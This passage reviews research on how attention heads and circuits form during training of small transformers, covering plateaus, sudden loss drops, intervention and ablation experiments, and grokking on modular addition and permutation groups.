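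The role of each kind of head is less clear. Giving nine of the heads that read only visible entries uniform attention raised the error on hidden entries from 0.014 to 0.19, while doing the same to groups of two or three other heads roughly doubled it. The larger group may have raised the error more simply because it contained more heads. As a rough comparison, giving five heads without a readable pattern uniform attention raised the error only from 0.0143 to 0.0158. The complete algorithm remains unknown, but Gopalani and colleagues ruled out nuclear norm minimisation, a standard method for such problems, because the network's solutions differed from that method's and had lower error.

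The third row of the table is more puzzling, because the earlier network received the final query, key and value matrices but didn't improve on the hidden entries. Gopalani and colleagues take this as further evidence that attention had little effect at that stage. Another explanation is that the transplanted heads could not work in the earlier network. The procedure, as described, moved the value matrices but not the output matrices, so every head's OV circuit combined a late value matrix with an early output matrix. The earlier network also lacked the position vectors that the final heads rely on. The result does show that the final query, key and value matrices alone were not enough to produce the drop.

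Gopalani and colleagues then did the reverse, giving a network the final weights for everything except one type of component, which they initialised randomly and trained. The MLPs and the vectors for the numbers improved without a plateau. The attention layers still went through a plateau and a sharp drop in loss, although the drop came earlier than in normal training. This is good evidence that learning to attend is abrupt on this task even when every other component already has its final weights. The vectors for positions were the slowest, with a drop just before step 40,000. This was later than when the whole network is trained normally, perhaps because the vectors had to fit heads that could no longer adapt to them.

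The components also developed at different times in the original run. The vectors for the numbers were close to their final arrangement before the drop, as expected, since copying already requires the network to represent numbers. The position vectors formed visible clusters by column only from about step 20,000, after the drop. The column heads must have had some usable information about columns before then in order to work, so the clusters probably mark when that information became better organized rather than when it first appeared.

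Gopalani and colleagues say the heads change during the sudden drop and show attention patterns from several training steps, but they don't plot each head's change over training or give the step at which it happened. Their ablations place the change only somewhere between steps 4,000 and 50,000. The copying test at step 14,000 narrows down when the behaviour changed, but a head could have begun to reorganise before then without affecting the output.

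A second experiment links the drop more closely to attention. Gopalani and colleagues gave the same task to a small GPT model, which reads the incomplete matrix and then writes out the full one token by token. This model needs attention even to copy, because it has to move the visible entries from the input to the output. Its sudden drop came when it learned to copy, and its heads switched from attending to a separator token to attending to the corresponding input entries. The network in the first experiment had learned to copy at the start of training without using its heads. At least in these two networks, the sudden drop came with the first skill that required the heads.

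### Heads that appear one after another

Both matrix networks had one main drop. Muşat's 24-layer network, which has one head per layer and follows chains of associations, improved in several steps that can be matched to individual heads.

A chain in this task leads from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The input lists these pairs, mixed with the pairs of three other chains, and ends with the starting token of each chain. Given A, the network has to produce B, C, D and E. Each token is a vector of random numbers with variance 1, so a network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 1. Muşat measured the error separately for each of the four outputs, which made the steps easier to tell apart than in the total loss.

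The network learned slowly for about 450 epochs. (An epoch here is only eight updates, so this was about 3,600 updates, and the entire run made roughly six passes through the training data.) The heads in layers 14 and 21 then appeared abruptly. The layer-14 head adds some information about the first token of each pair to the second. The layer-21 head uses this information to act as an induction head and retrieve B, and its appearance lowered the error on B. The layer-22 head followed quickly. It reused the earlier heads to get from B to C, and the error on C fell. The heads in layers 23 and 24 added D and E. The layer-24 head appeared much later than the layer-23 head, and Muşat suggests this is because it required larger changes to the existing circuit.

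The order in which the outputs improved is well supported. Muşat trained 64 other networks, with one to eight layers and eight heads in each, on chains of five steps, and the error always fell below 0.5 for the first token, then the second, and so on. It is less certain when the heads formed, since those dates come from a single run with a checkpoint every ten epochs. The particular layers don't seem to matter much. Three 12-layer networks trained on shorter chains each began with a head that joined the tokens of a pair, but their circuits differed greatly after that.

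Muşat confirmed the circuits by ablation in the finished networks. When Muşat forced each useful head to attend only to its intended token and gave every other head an uninformative attention pattern, the error stayed below 0.05. Removing one useful path at a time raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89 for all but the first head, which joins pairs. Removing that head's path raised the error to only 0.05 to 0.1.

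The later heads are supposed to depend on the first one, but removing it did little harm here because Muşat had already fixed the later heads' patterns by hand. They no longer needed the joined pairs to find the right token. The small effect is what one would expect if the first head mainly helps the others decide where to attend, but it means this ablation can't measure how much the intact network relies on that head.

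The only intervention on training changed the targets, not the heads. Muşat trained another 64 networks to predict only the last token of a chain, not the intermediate ones. All of them failed, even on chains of three steps, with a final error above 0.7. Muşat concludes that the intermediate answers act as a curriculum that lets the network learn one head at a time.

The experiment shows that the intermediate answers matter, at least within the 10,000 updates of these runs, but not that the layer-22 head could form only after the layer-21 head. Both might have been developing from the start, with the layer-22 head crossing the threshold later because its task was harder. One could test this by fixing the heads in layers 14 and 21 at their finished patterns from the start of training and checking whether the layer-22 head forms sooner.

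### Three circuits for one task

The chain network kept its first heads and built on them, but the network studied in *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) replaced its circuit twice, and accuracy jumped each time.

The task uses 64 kinds of item, 32 labels and three sets of rules that assign the labels differently. For example, "dog" might have the label 2 under the first set, 5 under the second and 8 under the third. The network receives four items labelled under the same set of rules, then a fifth item without a label. The fifth item is not among the four examples, so the network can't copy the answer. If the fifth item is "dog", the network must have learned its label under all three sets and must use the examples to identify which set applies. Each input is a random combination with noise added to the items, so the setting resembles online training, except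 that the network can store the 192 combinations of item and rule set in its weights.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP. In the unrestricted runs, accuracy paused at two levels before it became perfect:

| Circuit | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | 30–40% | The query item reads itself | The query item reads itself |
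| Semi-context | About 75% | The query item reads the labels | The query item reads itself |
| Full-context | 100% | Each label reads its own item | The query item reads the labels |

With the first circuit, the network ignores the examples and can only guess among the three possible labels for "dog", which gives an accuracy of about a third. The second circuit uses the labels in the examples but not the items they belong to. The third joins each item to its label, much as a previous-token head would, and then uses the pairs to identify the rules.

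It may seem strange that labels without their items should help. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simplified version that has two sets of rules and gives every item its own label. Suppose "dog" is 2 under the first set and 5 under the second, and one of the examples has the label 5. Under the second set, 5 belongs to "dog", but "dog" isn't among the examples. The first set must therefore apply, and the answer is 2. With K kinds of item, the chance that the examples contain the telltale label is

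p = 1 − C(K−2, 4) / C(K−1, 4) = 4 / (K−1)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. If the label is missing, the network has to guess between two answers, so

expected accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + 2/(K−1)

The formula predicts an accuracy of about 79 per cent for 8 kinds of item, 63 per cent for 16 and 56 per cent for 32. Networks that Minegishi and colleagues restricted to the semi-context circuit matched these predictions almost perfectly. The formula also explains why networks with 128 or more kinds of item go straight from the first circuit to the third, since the second would be barely more accurate than guessing. It doesn't directly explain the 75 per cent in the main experiment, where several items share a label. In that experiment, some labels are presumably more common under one set of rules than another, which would give the network more information.

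Minegishi and colleagues follow the circuits with three measures. If p(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j, the examples occupy positions 1 to 8 and the query item is at position 9, they are:

bigram = p(9, 9)

label attention = p(9, 2) + p(9, 4) + p(9, 6) + p(9, 8)

chunk example = [ p(2, 1) + p(4, 3) + p(6, 5) + p(8, 7) ] / 4

They place the boundaries between phases where accuracy rises by more than 0.025 within 100 steps, and report that the measures shift at these boundaries. The plots show a close match but can't establish which change came first. In an earlier workshop version, *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), the horizontal axis runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so a gap of 5,000 steps at step 100,000 takes up less than 1 per cent of its width.

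The measures also have high baselines. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score 0.44 on label attention and 0.26 on the chunk measure. The plotted values stay below 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, so they could come from a head that has begun to attend to the labels or from one that has only stopped attending to the query item. The attention maps show a more specific pattern, which makes the second possibility less likely.

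The better evidence comes from intervention. Minegishi and colleagues restricted each network, from the start of training, to the attention connections of one circuit. Each network levelled off at the accuracy of the corresponding phase. The one with the full-context circuit's connections reached 100 per cent "in single step", which presumably means in one jump rather than after one update. The unrestricted network had to go through the earlier phases. A network can therefore learn the final solution without the first two circuits, and the delay in normal training seems to come largely from finding the right attention pattern. The jump also required learning the OV circuits and the MLP, which the restricted networks still had to do.

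Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the four examples, which breaks the link between items and labels but keeps the same set of labels. Accuracy on these shuffled inputs rose during the second phase, which gives some independent support to the idea that the network was using the labels and ignoring which items they belonged to.

These results come from networks with one head per layer. When Minegishi and colleagues used two or more, accuracy rose smoothly and the separate jumps largely disappeared. In the two-head network, one head kept the non-context pattern, while the other passed through something like the semi-context pattern around step 30,000 and ended up with the full-context pattern. Accuracy did not jump around step 30,000. Minegishi and colleagues call this hidden circuit emergence.

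*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) may explain how heads come to divide the work. In its experiments, all heads first compete for the positions that matter most statistically. One head then starts learning a new pattern while the others compensate. If the heads in the two-head network behave similarly, one could keep producing memorised answers while the other reorganises, and accuracy would be less likely to jump.

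However, the evidence for a hidden circuit in the two-head network comes from attention measures, which don't show whether the network was using the second head at step 30,000. Ablating that head at checkpoints around this step would show whether it had already taken over part of the task or whether only its attention pattern had changed.

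## Does the attention pattern begin to change before accuracy does?

In most of the studies described so far, attention heads and accuracy changed at about the same time, but the measurements were too coarse to show which changed first. Gopalani and Hu (NeurIPS 2025) tracked both through a single plateau and found that attention began to improve while the loss was still almost flat. They then shortened or lengthened the plateau by altering the attention pattern during training.

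### Sums over a moving window

In the moving-window-sum task, the network copies the first of 16 inputs and then writes the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The inputs are random numbers between 1 and 16. For example:

inputs: 5, 14, 3, 9, 9, 16, 1, 2, 11, 7, 12, 4, 8, 15, 6, 10

outputs: 5, 2, 0, 12, 1, 8, 0, 3, 13, 1, 2, 16, 12, 6, 4, 16

The second output is 2 because 5 + 14 = 19, which is 2 more than 17. The third is 0 because 14 + 3 = 17.

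The network's single attention head feeds into an MLP. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention because Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, had traced similar plateaus to the small gradients that softmax can produce. Training is online, with a new batch of 256 sequences at every step. There are 16^16 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, so the network almost certainly never sees the same one twice. Accuracy is measured only on the 16 outputs, but the training loss also covers the input numbers, which are random, so even a perfect network has a loss above zero.

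### What the network does on the plateau

During the plateau, the network gets the first output right and does poorly on the rest. Gopalani and Hu call this a partial solution, and its accuracy is very low. The most common sum, 0, occurs one time in 16, so a network that copied the first number and answered 0 everywhere else would average about 12 per cent.

The network also tends to write the same number over and over. Gopalani and Hu measure this with the repetition frequency:

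ρ = (number of outputs that equal the next output) / 15

The frequency is low before training and climbs to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps, so about 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs match. In correct answers, only about 6 per cent of pairs would match, and the example above has none.

The repetition comes with a change in the hidden states, the vectors from which the network reads off its outputs. Gopalani and Hu compare the vectors h_i and h_j at two output positions by their cosine similarity:

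cos(i, j) = (h_i · h_j) / (‖h_i‖ ‖h_j‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Early in training, the average over all pairs of outputs except the first rises to about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. Because the network normalises each vector just before the final layer, nearly parallel vectors produce nearly the same token scores, so the network outputs the same number at each position.

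The collapse occurs in the attention layer. The vectors entering it are not parallel and keep roughly the same length, while the vectors leaving it are almost parallel and quickly grow longer. This would be expected if the head added nearly the same large vector at every output position. For example, if the original vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, adding a vector of length 4.4 that is perpendicular to all of them raises their cosine similarity to 4.4² / (1 + 4.4²), or about 0.95. The head is therefore active during the plateau, but it gives different output positions almost the same information.

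Gopalani and Hu tested whether the network picked up the repetition from its training data by using prefix sums, where each output is the running total of the inputs modulo 17. No input is 0, so neighbouring outputs are never equal. A network trained on this task did not repeat a number in neighbouring positions, but it still used only a few different numbers in each answer, and the cosine similarity reached about 0.8.

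Gopalani and Hu also tried the opposite, a task in which all 16 outputs equal the first input. The loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised the cosine similarity to about 0.5. The network soon repeated one number at more than 90 per cent of positions, even when it was the wrong number. They conclude that repetitive answers are easier for a transformer to learn, which probably explains why it produces them first. They leave open why training leads to collapsed hidden states.

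### Attention improves while the loss is almost flat

On this task, the attention pattern begins to change before accuracy does. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely falls, but the attention progress measure (the share of attention on the tokens that each output requires) rises noticeably, and repetition and cosine similarity both decline. The loss drops sharply only afterwards.

The attention measure covers only the QK circuit, but cosine similarity fell at the same time, which suggests that the head's output was changing too. The vectors at different output positions were becoming more distinct, as expected if the head had begun to send different information to each position. Ablating the head at several steps between 50 and 150 would test more directly whether the network was already using the new pattern.

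The task itself may explain part of the delay between attention and accuracy. Suppose a head has learned to read the 14 in 14 + 3 but not the 3. The other number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 16, so the best guess at the sum is right one time in 16. Without either number, the best guess is 0, which is also right one time in 16. Reading only one number therefore doesn't improve accuracy, and it lowers the best achievable cross-entropy loss on that output only from about 2.83 to 2.77. With both numbers, the loss can fall to 0. A head can thus learn a good deal about where to attend before the loss falls much, especially if it still attends to many irrelevant tokens too.

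During the delay, the attention measure was still moving toward its final value near 0.8, and the later layers may not yet have learned to add the two numbers. The delay therefore does not mean that the network already contained a finished circuit.

### Scaling attention up or down

To test whether attention affects the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the head's attention to the required tokens by a constant c during training, at every output except the first. At the last output, the head can attend to 32 tokens, so if it attends to them all equally, the two required tokens receive about 6 per cent of the total. Setting c to 10 raises their share to 40 per cent, while setting it to 0.5 lowers their share to about 3 per cent, and 0.2 lowers it to about 1 per cent.

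With the multiplier c set to 10 from the start, the network learned the task faster and repeated itself less. Cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and only very briefly. Gopalani and Hu also trained some networks normally for 25, 50 or 75 steps before setting c to 10. In each case cosine similarity dropped immediately, and the network then repeated itself less and converged on the solution. With c set to 0.5 or 0.2 from the start, the plateau, the repetition and the collapse all lasted much longer.

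These results are much stronger evidence than the timing alone, because Gopalani and Hu changed the attention pattern and the length of the plateau changed in the expected direction. The networks with a small multiplier still learned the task eventually, which isn't surprising with linear attention, since a head can make up for a multiplier of 0.2 by learning attention scores five times as large.

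However, the multiplier c has two effects. If the head gives token j, with value vector v_j, an attention of A_ij, the token contributes c · A_ij · v_j to the output at position i. A larger c increases this contribution and also makes the loss more sensitive to A_ij, so the scores for the required tokens get a stronger training signal relative to the others. The network might have learned faster because later layers received better information from the start, because the head itself learned faster, or both. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) similarly found that pushing attention towards the right tokens shortens the delay in grokking, but they attribute that delay to memorisation, which online training rules out.

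### Starting with finished parts

Gopalani and Hu then took parts from a fully trained network, froze them in a new one and trained the rest from random initial weights. This method is related to clamping, which other researchers have used to study induction heads.

| Parts taken from the finished network | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Long plateau; cosine similarity reaches about 0.95 |
| Embeddings, query and key matrices | No significant plateau; cosine similarity reaches about 0.45 |
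| Embeddings and all four attention matrices | No significant plateau, slightly faster; cosine similarity reaches about 0.15 |
| MLP or embeddings, together with the output layer | Long plateau, repetition and collapse all remain |

The embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) have to be supplied with the query and key matrices, because those matrices produce the right pattern only when they receive the vectors they were trained on. The model in the second row is therefore given more than the QK circuit. But the embeddings alone are unlikely to explain the improvement, because supplying them without the attention matrices did not remove the plateau.

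Once the right attention pattern was in place, the other parts of the network learned quickly, while a finished MLP made no qualitative difference to the plateau. Gopalani and Hu conclude that learning the attention pattern is a major bottleneck. Their earlier study with Lubana, on matrix completion, supports this, since attention layers still went through a plateau when everything else in the network was already in its final state.

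The difference between the second and third rows shows that the OV circuit also contributes to the collapse, even when the head attends to the right tokens. When the network had to learn its own value and output matrices, cosine similarity rose to 0.45 rather than 0.15.

### Why attention might be slow

The experiments with finished parts show that the rest of the network can learn quickly when the attention pattern is correct, but not why the pattern takes so long to form in normal training. Gopalani and Hu say this is an open question.

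Supplying a finished attention pattern changes what every other part of the model learns from, which makes the result hard to interpret. In a normal run, the MLP at first receives a mixture of many tokens, so its gradients contain little information about how to add two particular numbers. With the finished pattern, it receives the right numbers from the first step. The other parts also affect how attention learns. The gradient reaches the query and key matrices through the OV circuit, the MLP and the output layer. If these are still random, the gradient may contain little information about where the head should attend. Attention could then be the last part to improve mainly because the others have to improve first.

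Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show that this happens in a simpler network. The network reads a string of symbols and has to decide whether it contains one particular symbol. It has one softmax head and a linear output layer. If α_i is the attention score for symbol i, γ_i the total share of attention that symbol i receives, and β_i its weight in the output layer, the network computes

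f = Σ_i β_i γ_i − 1

and a small change in one attention score affects the result by

∂f/∂α_i = γ_i ( β_i − Σ_j γ_j β_j )

The bracket compares the output weight of symbol i with the average over all the symbols that the head reads. If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol, so moving attention between symbols doesn't change the answer and the attention scores receive no gradient. The output layer therefore has to give the target symbol a different weight from the others before training can change the attention scores.

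Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one training step on attention followed by any amount of training on the output layer fails for at least one target symbol, if the head starts with uniform attention. One step on the output layer, one on attention, and then further training of the output layer does work. In experiments with 50 symbols and a fixed training set of 12,500 strings, they compared different orders of training over 50 random initialisations:

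| Order of training | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 |
| One step on attention, then the output layer | 0.76 |
| One step on the output layer, then one on attention | 1.00 |

When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both parts together as usual, the output weights separated first. In one run, the head's attention began to shift toward the target symbol at about step 31 and was almost entirely on it by about step 127. They suggest that this mechanism may help explain abrupt learning in larger transformers, including the results of Gopalani and Hu.

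The two studies appear to conflict. If attention needs only an informative output layer to start changing, then supplying a trained output layer and MLP should have shortened the plateau on moving-window sums, but it didn't. One possible explanation is that the MLP didn't work in the new network, because it had learned to process vectors from a trained OV circuit and the new value and output matrices were random. The gradients that reached the head may therefore have been as uninformative as before.

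A decisive test would start with every component already trained except the query and key matrices, and train only those two. If the plateau disappeared, that would mean attention is slow in normal training because the OV circuit and the later layers must be learned first. If the plateau remained, that would mean learning to attend to the right tokens is hard in itself. The matrix-completion experiment came close to this test, and the drop happened earlier than usual, but the value and output matrices were also random.

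Freezing parts of a network may also hide how they normally develop together. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* objects to training in separate stages because some features of the learning process can be captured only by analysing value and attention parameters together. The order in which parts must learn may also depend on the number of heads. On one of Han and Ghoshdastidar's other tasks, where a string has to contain two target symbols, a four-headed network reached 94 per cent accuracy with only its attention trained. They suspect that some heads happened to start with output weights that favoured a target.

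### Softmax, deeper networks and other tasks

Linear attention is unusual in practice, so Gopalani and Hu repeated the main training run with softmax. The network again repeated itself and its hidden states collapsed, and the plateau was longer than with linear attention. Networks with 2, 4 or 6 layers also learned abruptly. Their hidden states were less similar in the early layers and approached a cosine similarity of 1 towards the last. The plateau also remained with several heads, different vector sizes or a simpler optimiser (stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam). However, Gopalani and Hu report their interventions on attention only for the linear network.

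They also trained networks on six other tasks and recorded what the network could already do during the plateau:

| Task | What the network must write | Partial solution |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix sum | The running total, modulo 17 | The first output |
| Permutation | The inputs in a specified order | The right numbers in the wrong order |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers with up to four digits | The leading digit, 0 or 1 |
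| Histogram | How often each input occurs in the sequence | One number, repeated throughout |
| Reversal | The inputs in reverse order | Repeated numbers, very briefly |
| Copying | The inputs in the same order | Repeated numbers, very briefly |

Copying and reversal also require the head to attend to a different token for every output, yet their plateaus are very short, so learning a precise attention pattern is not always slow. In copying, each output depends on one token, and any extra attention to that token makes the right answer more likely. In moving-window sums, attention helps almost not at all until it covers both numbers. Gopalani and Hu say only that reversal may be easier, but this difference could explain why.

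The histogram result is weaker evidence about attention. Gopalani and Hu measured progress in just the first of the network's two layers, because only that layer had a consistently readable pattern in the finished networks.

Representation collapse also appears early in the training of language models. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 science questions to checkpoints of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared the hidden states for eight generated tokens. Their cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and exceeded 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements don't include attention patterns, so they can't show whether better attention ended the collapse.

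*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* gives the best evidence that attention is also a bottleneck when it uses softmax. In one of its tasks, a one-layer network with eight heads takes 16 random bits as input and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the number of ones among a few particular input bits is odd or even. As with the moving sums, having only some of those bits does not help.

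The researchers added a constant c to the attention scores of the required bits before the softmax. This multiplies the attention weights of those bits by e^c relative to those of the other bits, so the intervention closely resembles that of Gopalani and Hu. When each output depended on three bits, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. When each output depended on eight, the network solved the task in under 1,000 steps with the intervention but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. The intervention also removed the plateau in a four-layer network that had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change.

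The timing looks different when this softmax network trains without help. It learns the output bits one at a time, and each one produces its own drop in loss. In the example the researchers examine, two heads still had roughly uniform attention at step 2,500 and had settled on the required bits by step 3,000. Their attention narrowed in the same short window in which the loss on that output bit fell. At the resolution of those plots, attention and performance changed together, whereas Gopalani and Hu found that attention visibly changed first with linear attention. The scores inside the softmax may have been changing earlier, since small differences between scores barely affect the attention weights when a head attends over many tokens, but the published curves show only the weights.

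## In grokking, does the circuit form when validation accuracy jumps?

In most of the online experiments described so far, attention and accuracy changed at about the same time. In grokking, the gap can be much longer, because memorised answers can mask a new mechanism. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, a general circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs (one update each) before validation accuracy jumped. The researchers could measure this growth because they had first worked out the finished network's algorithm.

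### Addition as rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/P. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and multiples of P have no effect because they become full turns.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that each unit is 72°. The angles are 216° and 288°. They add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the angle of 2. The network stores only the cosine and sine of each angle, so it needs two identities from trigonometry:

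cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In the example, the first line gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144°. The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 the scores are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network answers 2.

With a modulus of 113, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one on a single frequency. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

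The evidence that the network works this way comes from ablation. Removing the five key frequencies from the network's output scores made the loss worse than chance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

### What the four heads contribute

At "=", each head splits nearly all of its attention between the two operands. The weight it gives to a is close to

A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

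with one frequency per head, and this formula explains about 98 to 99 per cent of the variation. It also shows how a head can multiply. Leave out the β term, write x for cos(wa) and y for cos(wb), and suppose that the OV circuit copies x and y. The head's output is then

A·x + (1 − A)·y = (x + y)/2 + α(x² + y²) − 2α·xy

The last term contains cos(wa) cos(wb), one of the products the identities require. Two of the heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The MLP presumably produces most of the products at the other three frequencies.

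The remaining two heads both have attention patterns at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so whatever weight one gives to a, the other gives to b. Their OV circuits are almost identical, so adding their outputs cancels the weights and leaves x + y. Together they pass on both embeddings at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these two heads to enlarge them.

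Because the weights cancel, the variation in these two heads' attention patterns has almost no net effect. If the patterns had sharpened when validation accuracy jumped, the change would have had very little effect, even though it would have looked important.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two progress measures to follow the circuit through training. They write the network's output scores, over all pairs of a and b, as a sum of waves. The circuit should produce exactly the waves that depend on a + b at the five key frequencies.

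restricted loss = the loss when only the key waves (and a constant) remain

excluded loss = the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed

Restricted loss falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. Excluded loss falls while the network memorises, then rises if the network comes to depend on the circuit even for examples that it had already memorised. Neither measure needs validation accuracy to move first. The two measures divide training into three phases:

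| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights falls slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Four other runs with different random initialisations went through the same phases. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases ended at different times.

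### Why accuracy waits

The network's score for an answer is the sum of what it has memorised and what the circuit contributes. On a training example the two agree. On an unseen sum, the memorised part has no reason to be right and may strongly favour some wrong answer. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this plays out:

| Stage | Memorised part | Circuit | Training example | Unseen sum |
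|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early circuit formation | 10 | 4 | Right by 14 | Wrong by 6 |
| Late circuit formation | 9 | 6 | Right by 15 | Wrong by 3 |
| Cleanup | 3 | 12 | Right by 15 | Right by 9 |

Between the first two rows, the circuit grows by half, but training accuracy is already perfect and the model still gets the unseen sum wrong. The training loss hardly changes because the circuit's contribution replaces the memorised one. The model gets the unseen sum right only when the circuit's contribution exceeds the memorised one. If this happens for most unseen sums at about the same time, validation accuracy jumps.

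Weight decay causes the network to shift from memorisation to the circuit. Once the network fits the training set, the training loss does little to change the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them all. The circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so relying on it more can lower the sum of the training loss and the weight penalty. By the cleanup phase, the circuit solves the training set by itself, and the memorised part mostly just adds to the weight penalty.

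Nanda and colleagues also did the cleanup themselves, keeping only the key frequencies at earlier points in training. Accuracy was then higher than in the intact network. They take this to mean that the network could already generalise and only had to lose the noise. For a technical reason, I would put less weight on the accuracy result than on restricted loss.

The filter runs over all 12,769 sums, including the training examples, whose memorised answers also follow the rule. So a network that had only memorised would still leave a faint trace at every frequency, and accuracy does not depend on how strong the trace is. Restricted loss is much less affected, because tiny scores give a loss close to chance.

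### Was the circuit finished before the jump?

The circuit began to form soon after memorisation, and by epoch 9,400 the network already relied on it for the training examples. But the circuit was still improving as validation accuracy rose, since restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, with a bend in the curve at about the point where validation loss began to drop. These measurements support a slightly weaker claim than that of Nanda and colleagues, who write that the circuit forms well before grokking occurs.

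The researchers took the frequencies from the finished network, which could make the measure circular. They also calculated excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and took the highest, a method that requires no knowledge of the final circuit. They report broadly similar curves.

### Group composition, without any attention heads

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) applied the same method to the composition of permutations of five objects, a task that Power and colleagues had also used. There are 120 such permutations, which make 14,400 pairs, and the training set held 40 per cent of the pairs. The main network has embeddings for the two inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output layer, but no attention heads.

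The algorithm generalises rotation. The network represents each permutation by a matrix ρ, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is highest when the three matrices multiply to the identity, as they do for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

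A group has several suitable families of matrices, called representations, and the main network uses two of them. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to those produced by an odd number, so it can only narrow the 120 possible answers to 60. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer. Removing the sign representation from the output scores raised the loss to 0.0006, while removing the standard representation raised it to 7.23, which is worse than guessing.

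Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases on a longer timescale. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation ran from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. The network learned the sign representation at around epoch 250, but it learned the standard representation, which matters most, only at around epoch 50,000, more than halfway through the circuit-formation phase. The phase boundaries therefore don't by themselves show that the circuit was forming throughout the 85,000 epochs before accuracy jumped.

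That still leaves about 37,000 epochs between when the standard representation appeared and when cleanup began. The representation appeared suddenly, at about the same time in the input embeddings and the output layer. So this network changed abruptly inside with no jump in validation accuracy, and no comparable new structure formed when accuracy jumped later. But in a separate run, accuracy rose in two stages because the network learned different representations at different times, so new structure can also produce a jump.

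The main network has no attention heads, so a change in attention can't explain its delay. Chughtai and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with four heads on seven groups, and the finished transformers used the same algorithm.

### Circuit efficiency

The account so far assumes that the general circuit is cheaper than memorisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this assumption into a theory with testable consequences. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores, or logits, from small weights. Training with weight decay minimises

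total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Suppose a memorising circuit needs weights with a squared sum of 100 to produce some score, and a general circuit needs 36. Both fit the training set, but moving from one to the other cuts the penalty by almost two-thirds.

According to the theory, grokking requires both a memorising circuit and a general one, and the general circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits and training adjusts only how strongly each one counts. With all three conditions met, the general table's influence had only begun to grow significantly by step 2,500, and it then displaced the memorising table. When they made the general table less efficient than the memorising one, its influence never grew. When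 both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but it can't explain why a real circuit takes so long to form, because the slow learning is built in.

The theory also predicts how the size of the training set affects each circuit's efficiency. A general circuit already gives the right answer for any added example, so its efficiency stays the same. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. At some critical size the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of both kinds of circuit at various dataset sizes and report that the results match these predictions.

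They then continued training a grokked network on a much smaller dataset, below the critical size, and its validation accuracy fell again, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, a network's validation accuracy showed a delayed rise to only 83 per cent (semi-grokking). Ungrokking is the more persuasive result. If grokking happened only because the general circuit is hard to find, a network that had found it should keep it when some examples were removed.

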